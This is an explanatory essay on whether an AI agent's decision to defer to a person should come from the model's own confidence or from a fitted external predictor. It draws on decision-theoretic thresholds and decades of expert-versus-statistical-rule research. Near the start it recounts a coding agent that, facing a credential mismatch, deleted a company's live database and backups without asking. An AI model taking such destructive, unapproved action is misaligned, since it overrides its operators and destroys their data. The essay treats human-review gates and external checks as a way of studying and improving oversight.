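# Should a separate statistical predictor or the AI model itself decide when an agent defers?

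## What does it mean for an AI agent to defer, and who could decide?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, changing files, sending messages and paying out money. Agents are useful because most of these actions go through without a person looking at them. Some actions do need a person's review, so an agent must be able to defer, which means stopping before it acts and passing the decision to a person. The decision to defer can be based on the model's own estimate of whether it is right, or on a separate statistical predictor fitted to records of how earlier actions turned out. Psychologists have argued over a very similar choice, between expert judgement and statistical rules, since at least the 1940s.

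In April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working as a coding agent for PocketOS, which runs a management platform for rental businesses. According to PC Gamer, which drew on the account of the company's head, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credential mismatch. It responded by sending one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, which deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), though PC Gamer adds that the incident ended well with Railway's help.

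Futurism reports that when Crane pressed the agent afterwards, it wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and said it should have asked first. The model produced this explanation after the deletion, so it is poor evidence of what went on inside the model beforehand, though it does describe the missing step correctly.

The agent could have avoided deleting the database by abstaining or by deferring. Abstaining means declining to answer or act, which here would have meant leaving the credential problem alone and ending the job. Deferring means abstaining and handing the decision to a person or another system, which here would have meant stopping to ask Crane whether to delete the volume. A customer-service agent abstains if it tells a customer it cannot help with a refund, and defers if it puts the request in a clerk's queue. Deferral takes someone's time but completes a task that abstention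 would leave undone.

Developers already build deferral into agents, mostly with fixed triggers. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends handing over to a person when the agent has failed too many times, and before any sensitive or irreversible action, such as a large refund, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". OpenAI's documentation page *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a tool for cancelling customer orders. The model can still conclude that an order needs cancelling, but the run pauses until a person approves. Requiring approval for the delete command would have saved the PocketOS database, but it would also have paused every correct deletion. That is fine for a company that deletes a database twice a year. If a company handles thousands of refunds a day, however, approving each one brings back most of the work that the agent was supposed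 to take over, so the company will want to know which refunds a person needs to review.

### The deferral threshold

Suppose that a wrong action costs c_w and a review by a person costs c_r, with c_w the larger of the two. Suppose also that the reviewer always gets it right and that a correct action costs nothing. Let p be the chance that the action is right. Going ahead then costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, and deferring costs c_r whatever happens. The agent should go ahead only if

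(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_r, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c_r/c_w.

The deferral threshold is 1 − c_r/c_w. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. It falls to 0.5 if an error costs as much as two reviews and rises to 0.99 if an error costs as much as 100.

The idea comes from machines that read print. Chow's 1957 paper, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to decide how a machine should read worn or smudged characters, with a cost set in advance for each consequence of its decisions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit a 1970 paper of Chow's with the cost-based model of the "reject option", under which a classifier abstains whenever its expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of rejecting it. A company that cannot assign a cost to errors can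 instead set the highest error rate it will accept and let the agent act as often as that allows, or set the share of cases the agent must handle and minimize the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that the best strategy either way is still a cut-off on the expected loss, with at most a random choice for cases that fall exactly on it. A refund department can therefore use a cut-off even if it knows only how many requests its staff can review in a day.

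Relaxing the assumptions changes the threshold only modestly. If the reviewer also gets 2% of cases wrong, deferring costs c_r + 0.02 × c_w, and the threshold in the 20-review example falls from 0.95 to 0.93. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula with a separate payoff for each of four outcomes: trusting a right output, trusting a wrong one, abstaining on a right one, and abstaining on a wrong one. With the original costs, the formula reduces to 1 − c_r/c_w. If stopping a correct action also causes a delay that costs as much as one review, the threshold in the same example becomes 19/21, or about 0.90.

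If losing a database is 10,000 times as bad as having a person review the action, the threshold for acting without review is a 0.9999 probability of success. Checking an estimate that high requires a very long record, since it takes about 30,000 deletions in a row without a mistake to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. For such actions, a fixed instruction always to ask is probably the best policy available. The choice between predictor and model is mainly relevant to the many actions where mistakes are serious but not ruinous and where records accumulate.

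For those, the hard part is estimating p. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and an agent puts its chance of success at 0.97 when the true rate is 0.85. It goes ahead, with an expected loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3 reviews, to save one. Over 100 such actions it makes 15 errors, equivalent to 300 reviews, where deferring every time would have used 100. An agent that reports 0.90 when the true rate is 0.98 defers, and uses one review to avoid an expected loss of 0.4. A needless deferral can never waste more than one review, but an action that should have been deferred can lose up to 19 more than deferring would have. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, for language-model agents, a constant bias in the estimates has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount.

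Not every error in p does harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. If the threshold is 0.95, an agent that reports 0.99 when the true probability is 0.96 still makes the right decision. But errors that put estimates on the wrong side lead to wrong decisions, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when its probabilities contain errors.

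### What makes an estimate good

An estimate of p can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the estimated probabilities match observed frequencies. If they match, about 90% of the actions given a 90% chance of success will succeed. Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 matches chance, and 1 is perfect.

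Subramani and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that is right exactly half the time and several scores someone might attach to its outputs. The table shows three of these scores and adds an overconfident one. The last column assumes that one error is as bad as 20 reviews and that the threshold is 0.95.

| Score | On right outputs | On wrong outputs | Calibrated? | AUROC | Cost of 100 actions, in reviews |
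|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 50 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | 0.5 | 100 |
| Hedged | 0.75 | 0.25 | no | 1 | 100 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.96 | no | 1 | 1,000 |

The base-rate score is perfectly calibrated, since every output gets 0.50 and half of them are right. But because every output gets the same score, the agent can't use it to choose cases and can only defer on all of them or none. The hedged score separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly, but it never reaches 0.95, so the agent defers on all 100. The overconfident score ranks the outputs just as well but is far more harmful, because both of its values clear the threshold and the agent lets 50 errors through.

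Records of past cases can be used to correct the hedged and overconfident scores. If they show that the outputs scored 0.99 were all right and those scored 0.96 were all wrong, anyone can relabel the scores 1 and 0, and the cost falls from 1,000 reviews to 50. No relabelling helps the base-rate score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) makes the general point that simple corrections after the fact can often improve calibration, whereas better discrimination typically takes changes to the model's design or training. The standard correction, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. A curve that only rises keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. It therefore matters in this dispute whether a model is merely overconfident, which is easy to correct, or cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, which is not.

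Two more measures depend on the threshold. Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent goes ahead without deferring, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Lowering the threshold usually raises both, and the result is easy to misread. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 refund requests, and one error again counts as much as 20 reviews. At 80% coverage and 2% selective risk, it makes 16 errors, equivalent to 320 reviews, and sends 200 cases to staff, for a total of 520. If a lower threshold raises coverage to 90% and selective risk to 4%, the total rises to 820. Selective risk is still under the 5% that a threshold of 0.95 seems to allow, but it is an average over all the cases the agent handles, and the agent got 20 of the 100 additional cases wrong.

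A score that better separates right answers from wrong ones can raise coverage and lower the error rate at the same time. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used a set of trivia questions to compare two ways of deciding which answers to release from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model: the model's own check of its answers, after calibration, and a separately trained checker. Switching from the model's own check to the trained checker raised mean coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On another set of questions, the same checker improved on the model's own check but still scored worse than never answering, so the result is better evidence of what a good ranking can achieve than of how reliably one can be obtained.

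### The candidates

Five kinds of decider turn up in the literature, and each produces a number to set against the threshold.

The simplest is the model's stated confidence. Someone asks the agent how sure it is, and it writes "97%".

The model's output probabilities can also be used to estimate its confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text as it writes, and the product of these probabilities gives a score for the whole output. Subramani and colleagues note that practitioners often rely on this score, although earlier studies found it poorly calibrated. Part of the problem is that the score depends on wording as well as content, so a correct command may get a low probability merely because there were several equally good ways to write it. Terven and colleagues avoid this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and comparing the scores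 that the model gives to the words "True" and "False". Stated confidence and output probabilities are both forms of self-assessment, meaning the acting model's own judgement of how likely it is to be right.

A probe reads the model's internal activity instead of its words. Subramani and colleagues average the activity at one layer over an entire output, then train a small classifier to predict from that average whether the output is correct.

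A second language model can also decide when the agent defers. It reads the task and the proposed action and assesses whether the action is right.

Finally, a fitted statistical rule could decide. For refunds, it might weight the amount, the age of the account, the number of earlier refunds and the number of times the agent has retried, then turn the sum into a probability. The weights are fitted to past refunds with recorded outcomes. OpenAI's approval switch is not this kind of rule because it doesn't estimate anything.

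### Three distinctions

Arguments about these candidates tend to conflate three distinctions, and someone who wins a point on one often assumes they have won on all three.

One question is whether the estimate comes from inside or outside the acting model. In the PocketOS case, Futurism quotes Crane as complaining that the agent was running with "explicit safety rules in our project configuration". But those rules were text for the model to read, and the model decided whether they applied to the command at hand. A pause in the surrounding software works whatever the model concludes. An external predictor, meaning any system separate from the acting model that estimates an action's chance of success, is also independent of the model's conclusions.

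Another question is whether a fixed rule or free judgement turns the facts into a verdict. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) draws this long-standing distinction between informal judgement, reached in the head or in a case conference, and mechanical prediction, which includes equations, actuarial tables, simple tallies and any computer program whose predictions are exactly reproducible. Its review of 136 studies found that mechanical prediction almost always did as well as informal judgement or better.

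Language models fit this scheme awkwardly. A language model that reads a case and offers an opinion behaves much more like the expert than like the equation. On a literal reading, a frozen model that always picks its most probable next word would count as mechanical, because its output is reproducible. But the older statistical rules were trustworthy because they always gave the same output for the same inputs and had been fitted to recorded outcomes, or at least checked against them. The language model's opinion has had no such check, and it may change if the same facts are worded differently. Putting a second language model in charge of the first therefore moves the decision outside the acting model but leaves it a matter of judgement. OpenAI's guide counts judgement as a strength. It compares a conventional rules engine for payment fraud to a checklist, and an agent to "a seasoned investigator"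 who notices suspicious activity that breaks no clear rule.

People most often miss the distinction between supplying information and combining it. An expert can be indispensable as an observer and still not be the one who should combine the observations. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the duration of the psychosis to highly interpretive judgements about the patient's character, and none was a psychological test score. Clinicians supplied the impressions, and the scale combined them with fixed weights.

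Agents can divide the work in the same way. Terven and colleagues pass the model's True-or-False score through a curve fitted on 500 questions with known answers, so the model supplies the information and a fixed rule produces the probability. A refund rule could likewise use the agent's "97%" as one of several inputs, weighted as heavily as the records justify. The five candidates look rather different from one another when sorted by how they divide this work.

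| Decider | Where the estimate forms | Rule or judgement | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | acting model | judgement | all that the model has read |
| Output probabilities | acting model | judgement, in the form of a number | all that the model has read |
| Probe | separate classifier | fitted rule | the acting model's internal activity |
| Second language model | separate model | judgement, unless someone fits it to outcomes | the task and the proposed action |
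| Statistical rule | separate program | fitted rule | recorded facts, possibly with the model's own confidence among them |

A probe is hard to classify because it takes all its information from inside the acting model but combines that information outside it. The argument that models have privileged knowledge of their own chances of success therefore counts only against predictors that ignore the model altogether, not against a probe or a rule that takes the model's stated confidence as an input.

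The question is whether the acting model or a separate predictor should produce the estimate that the deferral threshold applies to. The model would use its own judgement, while the predictor would apply a fixed rule fitted to records of past successes and failures. Either could use everything available about a case, including whatever the model can report or reveal about its own chances of success. The predictor still decides if its rule relies heavily on the model's confidence. If the model reads the predictor's estimate and then makes up its own mind, the model decides, however good the estimate was.

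## What did comparisons of experts and statistical rules find?

In 1939, five counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. Four of the five had doctorates, and all had considerable experience of advising students. A clerk predicted the same grades by putting each student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation fitted to an earlier group. The counsellors had both of those numbers too, as well as an interviewer's notes, tests of personality and vocational interests, further aptitude scores and an eight-page form on which the students described such things as their hobbies and the books in their homes. A counsellor also interviewed each student before classes began.

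The psychologist Theodore Sarbin published the study in 1943. The measure of accuracy was the correlation between predictions and grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the psychologist Paul Meehl's summary of the results. For the women, the equation's correlation was 0.70 and the counsellors' was 0.69. For the men, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.35. Meehl saw no significant difference between the two methods. Grove and Meehl later called the gap for the men significant, but there were only 73 men, so Meehl's earlier conclusion looks safer. Either way, the counsellors had interviews and extra tests but showed no visible advantage over a clerk who put two numbers into the equation.

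The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 parole study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He listed 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois, such as the crime, the sentence and the offender's age, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also judged the offenders' prospects, and Meehl's summary gives figures for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful, while every offender got a prediction from the count.

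Wittman's electroshock scale, which put fixed weights on clinicians' own impressions, beat the psychiatric staff by a much wider margin. Grove and Meehl list hit rates for five outcomes, from remission to no improvement. Across all 343 patients, these average 81% for the scale and 45% for the staff. The staff did worse even though they probably had some advantage, since a staff meeting also judged how each treatment had turned out.

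### Meehl's count

Meehl gathered the comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He found between 16 and 20, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. The exception later turned out to rest on inflated statistics, and Grove and Meehl would score it as a tie.

Meehl's conclusion was more cautious than his reputation suggests. Almost all the studies tested predictions of success in training or school, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he thought it was too early for a generalization as strong as Sarbin's. He also worried about whether the comparisons were fair. The studies gave too little information about how skilled the clinicians were, and only five reported results for each clinician separately. Some tested an equation on the same people whose data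 were used to set its weights.

That last practice makes the equation look more accurate than it is, because a formula fitted to one group partly reflects chance patterns in that group. The remedy is cross-validation, or testing the formula on new cases. In one study in Meehl's book, skilled readers of social-work files rated various features of clients' first interviews, and a crude formula combined the ratings to predict how much progress each client would make. Its correlation with progress was 0.62 in the group used to build it and 0.52 in a new group of 47. The same readers also predicted progress directly from the interviews, but those predictions had no validity at all, which suggests that the readers could identify what mattered in a case but could not combine it into a sound prediction.

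But many of the early results were ties. In 1936 Henry Chauncey compared an equation's predictions of 100 Harvard students' grades with those of three members of the freshman dean's office, who each worked alone. All four sets of predictions had correlations with the actual grades in the 0.60s, and the equation's was the second highest. In a study by Melton, 14 counsellors, all graduate students, predicted the grades of 543 freshmen after interviews of up to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly so.

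Grove and Meehl count ties between experts and a statistical rule in the rule's favor because the rule usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference in the Veterans Administration cost taxpayers at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a sound reason to prefer the rule for routine work, but a tie is not evidence that the rule predicts better.

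### Gathering and combining

The social-work readers were good at gathering information but bad at combining it. Jack Sawyer's 1966 review separated these two steps systematically. He sorted studies by whether the data came from a person in an interview or from a standard test, and by whether a person or a formula combined them. Formulas did at least as well as people, however the data had been gathered. The best results came from giving a formula both the test scores and the human impressions. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues wrote in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013) that later reviews support Sawyer's findings, and that people collect information effectively but are less effective at turning it into a decision.

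When Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the subject in *Science* in 1989, there were nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences. For a comparison to be fair, they said, the expert and the rule had to use the same data, and the rule had to be tested on new cases. In virtually every study they knew of, the rule equalled or beat the expert.

### The meta-analyses

Counting wins doesn't show how large they are. A meta-analysis can measure their size by converting the results of many studies to a common scale and pooling them. The largest in this field is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). It covered studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health, including diagnoses. It excluded studies in which the expert and the rule judged different people, or in which the rule had information that the expert lacked.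 That left 136 studies, which Grove and Meehl also rely on, with 617 separate comparisons. The meta-analysis used the median difference within each study as that study's result.

A study counted as a win for the rules or the experts only if the gap in accuracy between them was big enough to matter, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By that standard, the rules won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and 64 were ties. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate.

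Other analyses of the same studies are less favourable to the rules. Grove and colleagues report that rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. The count of 64 wins to 8 corresponds to 47% and 6%, the figures most favourable to the rules. At the least favourable figures, 33% and 16%, rules would still win about twice as often as experts. Grove and colleagues had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but Grove and Meehl could see nothing that the eight exceptions had in common. They suspect that experts did better in those studies through a mixture of chance and the additional information that many of them had.

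In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 92 results from 67 studies of mental health practitioners, covering 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the 48 results from the most stringent studies. This advantage depended on what was being predicted, which formula was used and how much information clinicians had. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, note that the advantage shrank when clinicians knew the base rate (how common the outcome was). They also quote Ægisdóttir and colleagues, who called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and urged both sides to be more temperate.

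Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and university admissions, where experts often know the job and the organization well. They found 17 studies with 25 separate samples. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
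| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The last row covers faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and completing a degree, and its figure for experts is based on only 161 students. Before any correction, the formula had a higher correlation than the experts in 24 of the 25 individual samples. The exception was a 1964 study in which faculty ratings of 38 students had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

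### Objections to the comparisons

The larger collection of studies makes it hard to blame the experts' results on poorly chosen experts. Meehl raised this objection himself, complaining that one study relied on "an otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician". But the judges in the larger collection ranged from people with no experience to highly trained medical specialists, and Grove and Meehl report that experience made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against the rules. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, which draws on 75 studies and 4,607 clinicians, does find that experience improves accuracy, but only slightly. Its effect size of 0.12 means that a more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53 times out of 100.

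Comparing the rule with the best expert instead of the average one, as a defender of expertise might want, requires identifying the best expert beforehand. As Meehl pointed out, the top expert in a single study may just be the luckiest of a group of roughly equal guessers, and it takes a long record to tell skill from luck. An organization with such a record could also use it to fit a rule.

In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information that the rule used and more, and the rule never had more than they did. The extra information may explain why an expert won, but it can't explain why a rule did. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, although some clinicians would say that time with the person is what they most need.

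A stronger objection is that the rules were tested on the data that produced them. One of the samples in Kuncel and colleagues' review contained only 35 employees, and the formula used six kinds of predictor, from interviews to written exercises. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with job performance, against 0.35 for the assessors' predictions. With so many weights fitted to so few people, a good part of that 0.78 is probably due to chance. The review therefore applies standard corrections that estimate how well each formula would do on new applicants. Under the strictest correction, the formulas lose their lead on two of the five outcomes, although the experts don't overtake them.

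In eight of the 25 samples, the formula gave every predictor the same weight, so it had no weights to fit. It was ahead in all eight, by between 0.07 and 0.17. Overfitting can't explain these leads, although they are much smaller than the largest in the literature.

Researchers may have been more likely to publish studies in which rules beat experts. Kuncel and colleagues accept that results could be missing. But three of their samples came from personal communications rather than published papers, and the formula did better in all three, by 0.07 to 0.09. In the larger collection, rules did better in 64 studies, and experts would need another 56 unpublished wins to match that. Selective publication has probably inflated the rules' average advantage somewhat, but it is unlikely to have created it.

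The most damaging criticism is that research on predicting crime measured unaided judgement poorly. By 2010, researchers had built more than 400 tools for assessing the risk of crime. Viljoen and colleagues examined nine reviews that bore on whether such tools beat unaided judgement, along with the 46 studies of judgement behind those reviews. They rated 89% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and only 12 of the 46 compared judgement with a risk assessment tool on the same people.

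In 41% of the studies, researchers inferred someone's judgement of risk from a legal decision instead of measuring it. If someone recommended an offender for release, for example, the researchers assumed that this person thought the risk was low. Yet people recommend release for other reasons too. The conditions also differed, because professionals usually made the unaided judgements as part of their jobs, while researchers always did the structured ratings, purely for research.

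A newer dispute was about the effect of feedback. In 2018 Dressel and Farid gave descriptions of real defendants to people recruited online, who predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. After each of 50 predictions, the participants learned whether they had been right, feedback that practising clinicians seldom get. When Lin and colleagues repeated the study without feedback in 2020, the tools did significantly better than the participants.

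The critics then carried out the review they had called for. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, registered their plan in advance and included only studies that directly compared tools with judgement. They found 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgements. The tools were significantly more accurate at predicting violent, sexual and general offending, even after the researchers allowed for risk of bias. At least for crime, this is probably the best answer to the criticism that the case for rules depends on bad studies, because it comes from the people who had made that criticism most strongly.

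The legal scholar Sonja Starr, whom Viljoen and colleagues quote, rightly objects that the average advantage of statistical rules over experts "is not drastic". Suppose an employer hires the half of its applicants who are predicted to do the job better. If it chose at random, 50 of every 100 people hired would actually belong to the better half. With the experts' correlation of 0.28 for job performance, the figure is about 59, and with the formula's 0.44 it is about 65. An employer filling a single post would hardly notice the difference, but one making thousands of such choices would, as would a company whose agent decides thousands of times a day whether to go ahead with a refund.

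### Medicine

Doctors have done better against statistical rules than psychologists and parole boards have. Across 41 studies that compared clinicians' prognoses with those of statistical models, the median AUROC was 0.71 for the clinicians and 0.73 for the models. Of the 124 usable comparisons in those studies, about 47% showed no significant difference, 25% favoured the models and 28% favoured the clinicians. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias, so they don't establish that doctors are as good as the models, but they cast some doubt on the idea that a rule will reliably beat experts in any field.

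*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, found that scoring tools generally predicted patients' outcomes better than surgeons' overall impressions did. Surgeons were good at telling which patients were more likely to die, but they consistently overestimated the risk of death. The best predictions came from combining the surgeon's impression with a scoring tool's output. Sawyer found much the same in 1966. These findings support giving a rule the agent's own confidence as an input.

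### Predictions about other people

The comparisons suggest that statistical rules predict slightly better than experts on average when people make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and someone records the outcomes. Ties are common, and in medicine the advantage may disappear. An expert can also do better than the rule in a single case by knowing a decisive fact that the rule omits.

These findings may not apply to agents, for two reasons. The experts in these studies were people, and a language model may not share their weaknesses, such as weighting the same facts differently from one case to the next. The experts were also nearly always predicting what someone else would do. Sarbin's counsellors predicted students' grades, and Burgess's psychiatrists predicted what offenders would do after release. An agent that decides whether to defer has to predict whether its own action will turn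 out right. The counsellors would have faced a similar task if they had been asked which of the 162 predictions to distrust.

The meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues could not have answered that question because, as Grove and Meehl explain, it left out comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement while the rule had to predict for everyone. The exclusion was sensible, since clinicians might otherwise have looked better merely by skipping the difficult cases, but that is the skill that deferral requires. Researchers have studied it mostly in a separate literature on confidence. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015), for instance, combined 36 studies that compared the confidence of 1,485 clinicians with their accuracy.

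Burgess's psychiatrists did decide for themselves which offenders to leave as doubtful. But his report doesn't show how many they left as doubtful, so nobody can tell whether they picked the right ones.

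## Why do simple rules beat experts?

In most of the comparisons, the experts had at least as much information as the rule, so the rule's advantage must come from how it combined the facts. Psychologists have four main explanations: experts apply their own standards inconsistently, give facts the wrong weights, neglect base rates, and rarely get good feedback on their predictions. A language model judging its own work may have only some of these weaknesses, and the record of human experts is a good guide to its performance only where it shares them.

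### The lens model

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, lets researchers measure inconsistency and poor weighting separately. It treats a judge as someone who can't observe the outcome and has to infer it from cues, such as test scores. A researcher fits two equations to the same cues, each of them a weighted sum. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the judge's ratings. Three correlations then describe how well the judge does:

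- R_e, the predictability of the outcome, is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- G, the match between the judge's weights and the best ones, is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations.
- R_s, the judge's consistency, is the correlation between the judge's actual ratings and the equation fitted to them.

If the judge knows nothing useful beyond the weighted cues, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome is R_e × G × R_s. Suppose a counsellor predicts grades with R_e = 0.6, G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.75. The predictions correlate with the grades at 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.41. If the counsellor applied the same weights to every student, R_s would rise to 1 and the correlation to 0.54. Finding the best weights while staying just as inconsistent would raise the correlation only from 0.41 to 0.45.

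The full equation has another term for what the judge knows beyond the weighted cues:

r_a = R_e × G × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is the judge's accuracy, and C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the ratings that the two equations leave unexplained. C is above zero if the judge notices something valid that the weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of facts. "Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for R_s, because a judge who faithfully follows a complicated pattern that no weighted sum can reproduce also gets a low R_s. The pattern has to predict the outcome well enough to make up for the lower R_s. With C at 0.1, the counsellor's accuracy rises from 0.41 to only 0.46, and C would have to be above about 0.26 for it to exceed 0.54.

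In practice C is usually small. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) averaged the results of lens model studies covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. C averaged 0.05, G 0.81 and R_s 0.80. On average, then, inconsistency and poor weighting reduced judges' accuracy by about the same amount. The median G was higher, at 0.91, so in a typical task inconsistency probably reduces accuracy more than poor weighting does.

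### Models of judges

The equation fitted to a judge's ratings can also be used to make predictions. Since it always applies the same weights, its accuracy is R_e × G, or 0.54 for the counsellor. An equation fitted only to a judge's ratings, without using any outcome data, should therefore often predict outcomes more accurately than the judge.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Clinicians believed the scores had to be read as a pattern, so the task should have favored them over a weighted sum. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings and compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The equation was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 cases. It was also more accurate in 72%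 of comparisons when he built it from about 86 patients and tested it on the rest.

The gain was small, however, from a correlation with the diagnoses of 0.28 for the average clinician to 0.31 for the average model. In the lens model equation, with R_e at 0.46, G at 0.68 and R_s at 0.77, the weighted cues contributed about 0.24 to the average clinician's correlation. Unmodelled knowledge, with C at 0.08, added nearly 0.05. Replacing the clinician with the model removed the inconsistency but also lost the contribution of that knowledge.

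Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than modelling each clinician separately. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average did no better, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the clinicians' inconsistency, raising R_s to 0.89, and it kept the knowledge that a model would leave out. However, it requires every clinician to rate every patient.

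Later work supports Goldberg's result and his modest figures. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that replacing judges with models of themselves helps slightly under almost any realistic conditions. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found that the models did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts. The inconsistency that such models can remove is therefore too small, on average, to explain a gap like the one Kuncel and colleagues found for job performance (0.28 versus 0.44).

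In hiring, though, inconsistency may reduce accuracy much more. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The study compared that overall rating with several weighted sums of the seven ratings. One method applied the same random positive weights to every candidate, and another drew new random positive weights for each candidate. The table gives correlations with supervisors' later performance ratings, averaged over 10,000 repetitions for the two random methods.

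| Method | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, redrawn for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, kept for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights for these candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Redrawing the random weights for each candidate roughly halved the accuracy, although the redrawn weights were no worse on average than the fixed ones. At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as the redrawn weights. Fixed random weights beat the psychologists in all 10,000 draws at Company B and 77% of the time at Company A.

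These figures pool the work of 23 to 30 psychologists in each sample, so some of the inconsistency may be disagreement between psychologists who were each fairly consistent. The table may therefore overstate how inconsistent any one psychologist was. This distinction matters little to a company comparing candidates whom different people have assessed.

### Does it matter which weights the rule uses?

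Poor weighting is easiest to see when experts compare unlike things. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people would let a strength on one measure offset a weakness on the other, but few know how widely each measure varies or how well it predicts success, so most can't say how much 70 test points are worth in grades.

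In a study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes also describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of the biopsies and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression equation that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

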